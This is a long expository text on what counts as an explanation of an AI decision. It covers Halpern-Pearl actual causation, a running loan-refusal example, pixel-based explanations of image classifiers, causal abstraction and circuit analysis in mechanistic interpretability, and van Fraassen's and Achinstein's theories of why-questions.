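Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the event would have happened without it. If the event would not have happened, the cause is a *but-for cause*. Applicant 2's postcode is a but-for cause of the refusal, because an applicant with the same details and an unlisted postcode would have been approved. Applicant 1's low income and high debt are not but-for causes, because changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed to the refusal.

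Halpern and Pearl therefore define an *actual cause* more broadly. A fact, or several facts joined by "and", is an actual cause of an event in a given context if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The fact and the event both occurred.
- **AC2.** Changing the fact would have prevented the event, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
- **AC3.** The fact contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the first two conditions alone. Without AC3, dropping a lit match and sneezing could count as the cause of a forest fire.

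*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which generalises the definition, sums up the idea: A is a cause of B if, given some suitable C, A is a but-for cause of B.

The versions of the definition differ over AC2. The 2005 version lets the other variables take values they did not have, provided that these changes alone would not have stopped the event. If we hold HighDebt at 0, contrary to fact, changing LowIncome from 1 to 0 turns the refusal into an approval, so the low income is an actual cause. The high debt is also an actual cause, by the same reasoning. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest when one match would have burned it down.

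Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened AC2 so that the other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. If we hold Applicant 1's debt at its actual high value and raise the income, the model still refuses the application. It approves only if we change both. The actual cause is now "low income and high debt", and each half is *part of a cause*.

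Halpern made the change because of cases in which one cause preempts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it caused the breakage and Billy's did not. Under the modified definition, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw counts as a cause. The older versions can also handle this example, but others kept finding counterexamples to them. Halpern does not claim to have proved the new version right, and thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

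The two versions disagree less about Applicant 1 than they appear to. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) reports that Halpern also suggests thinking of the whole conjunction as a "complete cause" and of each part as a cause. On that reading, both versions count the low income and the high debt as causes, and the modified version also treats them as parts of one complete cause.

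### What the listener already knows

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl build a definition of explanation on top of their definition of cause. They represent a listener's knowledge by K, the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an event relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The event occurs in every context in K. The listener already accepts that it happened.
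- **EX2.** In every context in K where the fact is true, it is a *sufficient cause* of the event, which here means that it meets AC1 and AC2 but may contain superfluous parts. Whichever possibility turns out to be real, the fact would be a cause if it were true.
- **EX3.** No smaller part of the fact meets EX2.
- **EX4.** The fact is true in some contexts in K and false in others. The listener doesn't yet know it, but has not ruled it out.

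An auditor knows the lender's rule and that the model refused Applicant 1, but has not opened the file. K contains seven contexts, one for each combination in which the applicant meets at least one of the three conditions. "The applicant's income is low", "The applicant's debt is high" and "The applicant's postcode is on the list" each satisfy EX1 to EX4, although the third is false. The definition as stated requires only that the auditor consider the fact possible. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that people usually expect an explanation to be true, and show how to add this requirement. Adding it leaves only the explanations about income and debt.

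When the auditor opens the file, K shrinks to a single context. Every fact in it is either certainly true or certainly false, so EX4 eliminates all the candidates. Under this definition, someone who knows both the rule and the data cannot receive an explanation of the refusal, because they already know why it happened. People do learn a fact and then say that it explains something, but Halpern and Pearl reply that the fact is an explanation relative to what the person knew before learning it.

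Applicant 1 knows the data but not the rule. For such listeners, Halpern and Pearl let K include different causal models as well as different contexts. An explanation then has two components, a piece of causal information and a fact. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos leads to cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job.

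Applicant 1 is therefore missing part of the rule, for instance that the model refuses everyone with a low income but approves some other people. The approvals matter because if the model refused everybody, income would not cause the refusal. The applicant does not need to hear about postcodes. However, the formal conditions don't quite give this result, because EX4 in the general definition still requires that the listener not know the fact itself, and Applicant 1 knows that the income is low. To get the verdict that Halpern and Pearl describe for Mr Johansson, one has to apply EX4 to the causal information and the fact together.

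"The applicant's income is low" can therefore explain the refusal to the auditor but not to the applicant. The definition depends on the listener only through what the listener knows. It doesn't require anyone to follow the explanation, accept it or be able to use it.

### Two correct answers for one applicant

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a version of the definition that Halpern published in 2016, which relies on the modified account of actual cause. It has three conditions, the first of them in two halves:

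- **EX1, first half.** In every context in K where the fact and the event both hold, some part of the fact is part of an actual cause of the event.
- **EX1, second half.** Making the fact true by intervention would produce the event in every context in K.
- **EX2.** No smaller part of the fact meets EX1.
- **EX3.** The fact and the event both hold in at least one context in K.

The later version adds the second half of EX1, which requires the fact to be enough for the event whatever else is the case. It also drops the 2005 definition's EX4, so an explanation no longer has to be new to the listener.

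Let K contain all eight possible combinations of the lender's three conditions. Anyone with a low income is refused whatever their debt and postcode, so "income is low" meets the second half of EX1. It also meets the first half, because the actual cause of a low-income applicant's refusal is the conjunction of all the conditions the applicant meets, including low income. The sentence cannot be made shorter and is true of Applicant 1, so it explains the refusal by itself, as does "debt is high". Chockler and Halpern describe an election with the same structure, in which three people may vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. The votes cast are jointly the cause of the victory, but each is an explanation by itself.

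"Income is low and debt is high" fails EX2, because half of it would have been enough.

| Fact about Applicant 1 | But-for cause | Actual cause, 2005 | Actual cause, modified | Explanation, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is low | No | Yes | Part of one | Yes |
| Debt is high | No | Yes | Part of one | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | No, each is enough | Yes | No, each is enough |

So the later definition excludes the one answer that would tell the applicant what to do. A lender who says only "Your income is low" has given a true explanation that meets every condition. The applicant can find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again, this time because of the debt. Woodward's definition avoids this because it requires a change that would alter the outcome.

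Chockler and Halpern considered and rejected a stricter rule, proposed by Mothilal and three colleagues in 2021, that an explanation must contain a whole actual cause, not just part of one. If K includes only applicants with unlisted postcodes, the pair explains Applicant 1's refusal under that rule, but neither half does. Chockler and Halpern object that the rule gives the wrong result for images. A classifier might label a photo "cat" because of the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Each of these seems a good explanation, but under the stricter rule only all of them together count as one.

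Their intuition fits the cat example better than the loan example. Someone who asks why a program labeled an image a cat usually wants to know what was enough to produce that label. A refused loan applicant has a foil in mind, namely approval, and wants to know everything that prevents it.

### From loans to images

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to a classifier by treating each pixel as a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value hides it. One more variable records whether the classifier still gives the original label. The paper treats the whole neural network as a single equation, so the definition can be applied without access to the network's inner workings. An explanation is then a set of pixels that produces the original label when all other pixels are hidden, but no longer does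 so if any pixel is removed from the set.

This is simpler than the definition it comes from. Chockler and Halpern prove that the first half of EX1 follows from the other conditions if the pixels do not affect one another, the pixels alone determine the output, and some other image would have received a different label. Covering an ear in a photograph doesn't change the pixels of the eye, and Chockler and colleagues argue that this is the independence that matters, even though pixels are correlated because an ear usually has an eye near it.

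Even so, exact explanations are out of reach for images of ordinary size, because the number of pixel sets to check grows exponentially. The team's software, ReX, finds approximate ones in three steps:

1. It cuts the image into four random rectangles and tests which combinations of them keep the label when the rest is hidden. It cuts the successful ones into smaller pieces and tests again.
2. It repeats this from 20 random starting points and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
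3. It starts with a fully hidden image and reveals pixels from the top of the ranking until the label returns.

Across four sets of photographs, these explanations covered on average 3% to 4% of the image for ResNet50 and ConvNext, and 14% to 22% for the third classifier tested, a vision transformer. ReX tests that the patch it reports is enough for the label by running the classifier on it, but it establishes only approximately that no smaller patch would do.

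### Explaining "no tumour"

A person can explain the label "cat" by pointing to the ears, but there is nothing comparable to point to when a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour", because the label means that something is absent. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition needs no change for such cases. The explanation is a set of pixels whose current values make the classifier output "no tumour". The set must include some pixels that, if changed, perhaps along with others, would make the classifier output "tumour".

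Few sets of pixels could guarantee the label, because a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain. Chockler and Halpern therefore use *partial explanations*, which have to meet each half of EX1 only with a certain probability. The first probability, α, is how often the pixels are part of a cause of the label, among scans with these pixel values and this label. The second, β, is how often fixing the pixels at these values produces the label.

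Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so nearly every scan in a sample of the general population is labelled "no tumour", whatever value a given pixel has. A single pixel could therefore score highly on both measures, but no doctor would accept it as the reason for the label. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

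Chockler and Halpern compare the result to how a radiologist justifies an all-clear to a colleague, by picking out the most suspicious regions and saying why their features do not indicate a tumour. Medical knowledge could also shorten the explanation. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size rules them all out. These arguments concern what the definition permits, and Chockler and Halpern did not test them on scans. They reported in 2024 that no existing tool could explain an absence, because the tools build explanations by ranking pixels, and in a scan without a tumour no pixel obviously ranks above the rest.

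### Several explanations of one image

A real classifier's output can also have more than one explanation, as in the invented case of Applicant 1. Chockler and colleagues show a photo of a starfish with four separate patches, each of which the classifier labels "starfish" when the rest of the photo is hidden.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, measured how often a classification has more than one explanation. They looked for up to ten non-overlapping explanations of how ResNet50 classified each of 3,923 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Only 333 photos had just one explanation. The most common number was three, found for 1,048 photos. The count depends heavily on how confident the classifier must be about a patch for it to count as an explanation. When the classifier had to be at least 90%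 as confident about the patch as about the full photo, 2,052 photos had a single explanation.

In principle, an image can have very many explanations. If a classifier checks whether at least half of an image's n pixels are green, and the image is entirely green, then any half of the pixels is an explanation. With n = 10, there are 252 explanations. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that no image of the same size can have more, counting overlapping ones.

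A single explanation can mislead. In one of the paper's photos, ResNet50 labels a picture of a tennis player "racket". Two of the explanations are patches that include part of the racket. A third is a patch of the player's shorts, and the classifier's confidence is slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of racket (about 0.23). A developer who saw only the first explanation would conclude that the classifier recognises rackets. Like Applicant 1, the developer would have a correct answer but wouldn't know that the shorts can also produce the same label.

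### Sufficient and complete explanations

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proposes stronger definitions as a remedy. A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the classifier gives the original label when given only those pixels. It is *necessary* if hiding only those pixels changes the label. A *complete* explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and contains no extra pixels.

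The distinction carries over to the lending case if hiding a fact means replacing it with an acceptable value. Low income is sufficient for Applicant 1's refusal but not necessary, because the high debt would still lead to refusal if the income were hidden. Low income and high debt together are both sufficient and necessary, so the complete explanation is the pair, and the applicant needs to be told both.

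In images, complete explanations can be much larger than sufficient ones. With ReX, a sufficient explanation took up about 4% of the image on average. Kelly and Chockler also looked for complete explanations on which the classifier was exactly as confident as on the full image, and these took up about 53%. In one photo of a washbasin, the sufficient patch was tiny, and the classifier's confidence in it was only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photo. The complete explanation covered 82% of the photo, so a person would learn little from it about where to look.

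Much of the 82% in the washbasin photo may be pixels that made the classifier less sure of its label. A smaller complete explanation already gave a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the original image's, and the software then had to add pixels that lowered the confidence until it matched. The large figures therefore do not mean that the classifier needs half of every image to recognise its subject.

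The experiments also showed a weakness in sufficient explanations. ResNet50 labels a certain photo "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small patch of it against a blank background. When Kelly and Chockler revealed a few more of the photo's own pixels (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20), the label changed to "adolescent newt". A patch that is enough against a blank background may therefore not be enough when more of the picture is visible, whereas the second half of EX1 requires the explanation to work in every context in K. This example shows that the two requirements differ for partly hidden images, although Chockler, Kelly and Kroening had treated them as equivalent.

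When K contains every possible input, the stricter requirement does match a definition used by XAI researchers who analyse classifiers with formal logic. They call a minimal set of features that guarantees the output an *abductive* explanation, and a minimal set of features whose alteration can change the output a *contrastive* explanation. Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as sufficient explanations over all contexts, and that contrastive explanations are actual causes in Halpern's modified sense. Applicant 1 has two abductive explanations, the income and the debt, and one contrastive explanation, the two features together.

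### Choosing the variables

All these verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. C can be a cause of E in one model but not in a closely related one. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug" because they think the argument should be about which model better represents the situation. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so the lender's limit for "high debt" cannot have caused anyone's refusal if it is built into the equation. If the limit is an endogenous variable instead, "the lender lowered its debt limit last month" can be the cause.

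The choice matters even when two programs give the same output for every applicant. Suppose the lender's software checks income first and checks debt only if the income is acceptable. A model with a variable for each check has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's story. Applicant 1 fails the income check, so the debt check never runs. If we raise the income while holding fixed that the debt check did not refuse the applicant, the software approves the loan. The low income is now the entire actual cause, and the high debt is not part of any actual cause. But if the applicant actually raised their income, the debt check would run and the software would still refuse the loan.

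Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case in images, where switching on one pixel switches off another, and note that no current tool accounts for such links. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening warn that treating inputs as independent is riskier for tables of data than for photographs. For example, an applicant who takes a second job to raise a low income may also pay off some debt.

Adding a variable can even create an explanation. Halpern and Pearl note that people have introduced gods to explain what they could not otherwise explain, and that doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations. Suppose someone adds a variable called FailsCriteria, which is 1 if the applicant meets any of the three conditions for refusal, and lets it determine Refuse. "You did not meet our lending criteria" then satisfies every condition of the later definition. Under the 2005 version,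 it would still not be an explanation for anyone who knew that applicants are refused only when they fail the criteria, because EX4 requires the listener to learn something.

For images, one must decide whether the variables are pixels or larger features such as ears, and what replaces the hidden parts. ReX uses a constant value, but Kelly and Chockler's definitions also allow another image as the background, and a patch that is enough to produce the classification against one background may fail to do so against another. The choice of variables also arises inside a neural network, where theories of causal abstraction are attempts to specify which variables are legitimate.

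### Choosing among valid answers

Even with the variables fixed, the definition may accept several explanations of an event. Halpern and Pearl offer two ways to compare them. The first is the explanation's probability, given what the listener knows, and the second is its explanatory power, roughly how likely it was in advance that the explanation, if true, would cause the event. More specific explanations tend to have more power but be less probable, so the two measures often conflict. The presence of oxygen, for example, is a highly probable explanation of a forest fire but has almost no explanatory power. Halpern and Pearl say they have no obvious way to resolve this conflict.

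Neither measure helps Applicant 1. Low income and high debt each guarantee a refusal, so they have the same explanatory power, and anyone who has seen the file knows that both are true. A third measure, the *degree of responsibility*, is more useful. It equals 1/k, where k is the number of facts in the smallest actual cause that includes the fact being scored. Applicant 2's postcode scores 1, while Applicant 1's income and debt score 1/2 each. Applicant 1's scores are still tied, but because they are below 1, the applicant can tell that fixing one thing will not be enough.

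People often break such ties by favouring whatever was abnormal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone cannot capture people's judgments about causes, and added a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens. Whoever applies the definition must still choose the defaults, because the equations do not determine them.

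## Causal explanations of what happens inside a neural network

ReX treats an image classifier as a single equation, so its explanations identify only pixels as causes. But anyone who has a neural network can also read every weight (a number set by training) and every activation (a number the network computes for a particular input), change any of them, and run the network again. With one variable for each activation, the network is a structural causal model whose equations are all known.

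Nobody could understand a language model's output by reading a printout of its weights, since even Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has about eight billion of them. Complete access can fail to produce understanding even of much simpler systems. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor they could observe completely, but failed to recover any meaningful high-level properties.

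*Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that looks for such properties in neural networks. Its researchers try to find a simple algorithm that a network carries out and show where in the network each step happens.

### Matching a small model to a large one

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a small causal model correctly describes a large one. Both models must respond in the same way to interventions.

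Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, A, B and C. A researcher suspects that it does so in two steps, first computing S = A + B and then S + C. Those two equations are the small model. The researcher can test it like this:

1. Propose a *mapping*, which specifies the part of the network that holds S and how to read the value of S from the activations there.
2. Run the network and the small model on a *base* input, such as 1, 2, 3. Both give 6.
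3. Run both on a *source* input, such as 4, 5, 1, and record S. In the small model S is 9. In the network it is whatever activations the chosen part has.
4. Run both on the base input again, but swap in the recorded value of S. The small model now gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too.
5. Repeat this with many other pairs of inputs.

The swap is informative because different hypotheses about the chosen part predict different outputs:

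| What the swapped part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| A + B | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| B + C | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| All three numbers | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Testing on ordinary inputs can't distinguish these hypotheses, because a network that adds B and C first gives the same total. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the small model's.

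Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as an equation. Let L be the network and H the small model. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the small model, and ω translates interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must lead to the same state as first translating the intervention and then running the small model with it. This is stricter than requiring perfect interchange accuracy, which is measured only on outputs and so can be perfect even when an intermediate step doesn't match.

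A small model that passes the test can explain a single output. For example, the network answered 6 because it added 1 and 2 to get 3, and then added 3. Researchers can also use the model to answer what-if questions, as Woodward requires, including questions about changes inside the network that no ordinary input would produce.

### Finding the parts

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of searching for such explanations. One starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for the places in the network that carry it out. This is difficult because a value such as A + B is seldom stored in a single neuron. The network might store it as the average of two neurons. Researchers therefore often redescribe a layer's activations along new axes before they swap anything. Geiger and colleagues report that one network trained to compare pairs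 of objects matched the expected algorithm only after researchers rotated the axes. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation until the swaps succeed as often as possible.

The other approach starts with a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and interprets it afterwards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers find one. They run the network on a normal prompt and on a version without the relevant information, then copy activations from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. The automated method ACDC repeatedly deletes the connections that matter least. Attribution methods are quicker because they estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

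An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the causes of one output on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. They build a more readable stand-in for part of the language model, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. The graph shows the features active on the prompt, with arrows that estimate how much each contributed directly to other features and to the output. Researchers remove the weakest arrows. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they still have to intervene on the original model to check that the model works the same way.

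### A definition and some criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid explanation in this field:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the neural network itself and not the software around it, such as the tools a chatbot can use.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to useful fictions that help people predict it.
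- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows an unbroken chain of steps from input to output, so citing a correlation or a purpose is not enough.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as the 12 in the adding example.

The first condition excludes some causes that a refused applicant might care about. If a network produces a credit score and a lender's staff choose the cut-off, a model-level explanation covers the score but not the cut-off.

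Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network sums A, B and C by adding B and C first. The explanation "it adds A and B first" is behaviourally faithful to that network but not explanatorily faithful. A language model's description of its own arithmetic can be wrong in the same way.

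More than one explanation may appear to meet the conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research teams that studied the same model on the same task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. To choose between such rivals, they collect criteria from the philosophy of science and treat three as the most important:

- **Simplicity.** This can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. The three measures may rank the same explanations differently.
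- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation gives high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it. Accuracy, by contrast, concerns the data that the explanation was fitted to.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small edit to the explanation E raises log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. "It adds A and B first, except when A is 7" is worth the extra clause only if the clause improves accuracy enough.

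The other criteria include making precise predictions, connecting observations that had seemed separate, and appealing to general laws.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough for the team to examine every possible circuit.

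The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving some 45,500 interpretations in total. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found both in the network, with 159 mappings that passed every swap test.

The explanations of the XOR network are incompatible because they propose different steps or put the same steps in different places. Applicant 1's refusal also had two correct explanations, but those were compatible, since low income and high debt both belong to one rule. Larger networks had more explanations. When the team increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer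 than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in the experiments. Fruitfulness is unlikely to help much with XOR either, since the task has only four basic inputs and leaves few new cases on which rival explanations could differ.

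However, some of the apparent disagreement may be superficial. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia family, all for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but a circuit found with one kind of word generally worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare words also worked. The team concluded that the circuits were different selections of connections for the same computation. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they applied them to small networks trained to follow two separate rules, and were able to tell the rules apart.

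This reduces the problem for circuits that differ only in their wiring, but it does not help when two readings describe different algorithms, as they did for XOR. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if the explanations all allow people to predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. If uniqueness matters, the team recommends stricter causal tests, including a check that whatever an explanation omits has no effect.

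The 2026 study by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues supports that check. They took ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are widely agreed, broke either the system or the explanation, and tested whether more than thirty measures of validity detected the damage. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also intervened on the parts that the explanation left out. A new measure built on this principle passed every test. Because the researchers constructed the mappings by hand, though, the study shows that a good test can reject broken explanations, but it doesn't show that only one explanation will pass.

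### When the mapping does the work

Everything so far depends on which mappings researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the swap test becomes trivial if any mapping is allowed. For any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some mapping makes every swap succeed, provided that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps. The mapping can be so complicated that it in effect works out the algorithm's answer and then chooses activations that make the network produce that answer.

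The team also tested this on Pythia models, which had to complete sentences about one named person giving something to another with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the mapping, nearly every swap succeeded at every stage of training, even in a model with random weights. Since that model could not do the task at all, it cannot have been using the algorithm to solve it. When the team allowed only linear mappings, which include rotations, the swaps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

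But the complicated mappings failed on test sentences with names that were not in the examples used for fitting. They had partly memorised those examples and would not meet a requirement of fruitfulness.

In a similar reply, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough standards, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets someone control the network, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People want to know what a network will do in cases they have not examined, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works will seldom help them predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which locating causal variables with linear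 mappings helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

Restricting researchers to linear mappings does not fully solve the problem, as a variation on the adding example shows. Suppose one neuron already holds the total, A + B + C, and sends it to the output, while a second holds A + B − C and connects to nothing. The average of the two is A + B. For the base input 1, 2, 3, the neurons hold 6 and 0, so their average is 3. For the source input 4, 5, 1, the average is 9. Raising the base average to 9 while keeping the same gap between the neurons gives 12 and 6, so the network outputs 12, as the two-step model predicts. Every such swap produces the predicted output. Yet the network has already finished adding by this stage, and deleting the second neuron would not change any output.

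*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in real language models. A *parasite feature* combines a direction that merely distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. One test examined how Llama 3.1-8B carries the one in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team found linear mappings that made such swaps work, but removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use those dimensions to add, but it is not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

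### Whether the level depends on a listener

These tests can reject a bad mapping, but they don't determine how detailed the small model should be. One argument is that this choice doesn't depend on who receives the explanation. In McDonnell's example of a pigeon named Sophie, the patches she pecks are enough to show that "red" explains her peck better than "scarlet". Whether a mapping keeps working on new inputs is also a fact about the network, whoever reads the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that when a network generalises, the structures it has learned contain its ideal explanation, which researchers try to extract.

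Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features, produce a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues think there may be no single true set of features, although researchers often regard this variation as a failure to find one. They think the right level depends on whether someone wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

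The lending case supports them. A shorter version of the lender's rule could combine income and debt into one variable, "unsuitable finances", and refuse anyone who has either unsuitable finances or a listed postcode. Every intervention on this version matches an intervention on the full rule, so both versions are valid, and both correctly predict the decision for every new applicant. The shorter version is better if judged by the number of variables. It is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether postcodes matter, but Applicant 1 needs to know that income and debt are both obstacles to approval.

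Someone who wants to define explanation without reference to a listener can reply that this makes the level depend on a task, not on a person. A computer could follow a precise instruction such as "Find the model with the fewest variables that predicts the effect of changing income alone" without knowing who will read the result. This works once somebody has chosen the task and the vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it and on the concepts the interpreter already has. They also measure how short a description is relative to a background theory, so an explanation that is short for an engineer may be long for an applicant.

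Whether a small model matches the network under a given mapping therefore does not depend on the listener, but when models at several levels match, the choice between them does, at least through the listener's purposes. A causal definition can count both versions of the lender's rule as explanations, but it does not determine which one the lender should send to Applicant 1.

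## Explanation as an exchange between explainer and listener

Even when a lender fully understands its own rule, causal definitions leave open much of the decision about what to tell Applicant 1. The exchange definition addresses this gap by tying an explanation to a listener's question, so the same true statement about the rule can explain a refusal in one conversation and fail to explain it in another. Philosophers of science worked out the idea first. Psychologists then applied it to everyday talk, and computer scientists have built it into dialogue protocols and chatbots.

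### Van Fraassen's why-questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that whether something explains a fact depends on the context as well as on the fact and the theory behind it. The words of a why-question do not fully determine what the person is asking, and the context supplies the rest. Van Fraassen represents such a question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- **P, the topic,** is the fact the person asks about, such as the refusal of Applicant 1.
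- **X, the contrast class,** is a set of alternatives that includes P. The other members are the foils, such as an approval.
- **R, the relevance relation,** determines what sort of fact the person wants in reply.

A statement A answers the question if P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A stands in relation R to P and X.

The relevance relation matters because two people can ask about the same fact, with the same foil in mind, and still want different kinds of answer. Someone who asks "Why does blood circulate through the body?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (the tissues need oxygen). Similarly, Applicant 2 could ask why the model refuses people from certain postcodes and want to know either how the condition got into the rule or what the lender hoped to gain from it.

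Van Fraassen described a context in which a shadow seems to explain the height of the tower that casts it. In his story, a man built the tower exactly tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset. If someone asks why the tower is so tall, "so that its shadow would reach the terrace" is a good answer. A defender of causal definitions can reply that the builder's wish, which came before the tower, explains the height.

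Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal definition does not restrict the relevance relation R, so any truth can explain any other. For any true statement A, we can let R be the relation that holds only between A and the topic, and A then answers the question. In Kitcher and Salmon's example, a person asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 instead of on another date, with astrological influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the planets' positions would count as an answer. Van Fraassen also had standards for rating answers, such as how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, but Kitcher and Salmon argued that a suitable choice of question could give an irrelevant fact the highest rating.

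The reply is that van Fraassen never meant R to be arbitrary. He says in the book that only scientifically relevant factors can be explanatory, and that context selects among them. This excludes the planets, but it is a major concession because the definition now depends on an account of scientific relevance that context does not provide. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen had described the pragmatics of explanation, meaning how context picks out an answer, without showing that explanation itself is pragmatic.

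In the lending case, if someone wants to know how the refusal came about, R should connect the refusal to the conditions in the rule that produced it. This restriction makes R a causal relation, so for this question the exchange definition has to include part of the causal one.

### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), defined explaining as a speech act, like promising or warning. A person explains something by saying or writing words, intending to make it understandable by letting the listener know that the words correctly answer a question. A clerk who says "Your debt is high" to answer Applicant 1's question is explaining, but a relative who says the same words as a reproach is not.

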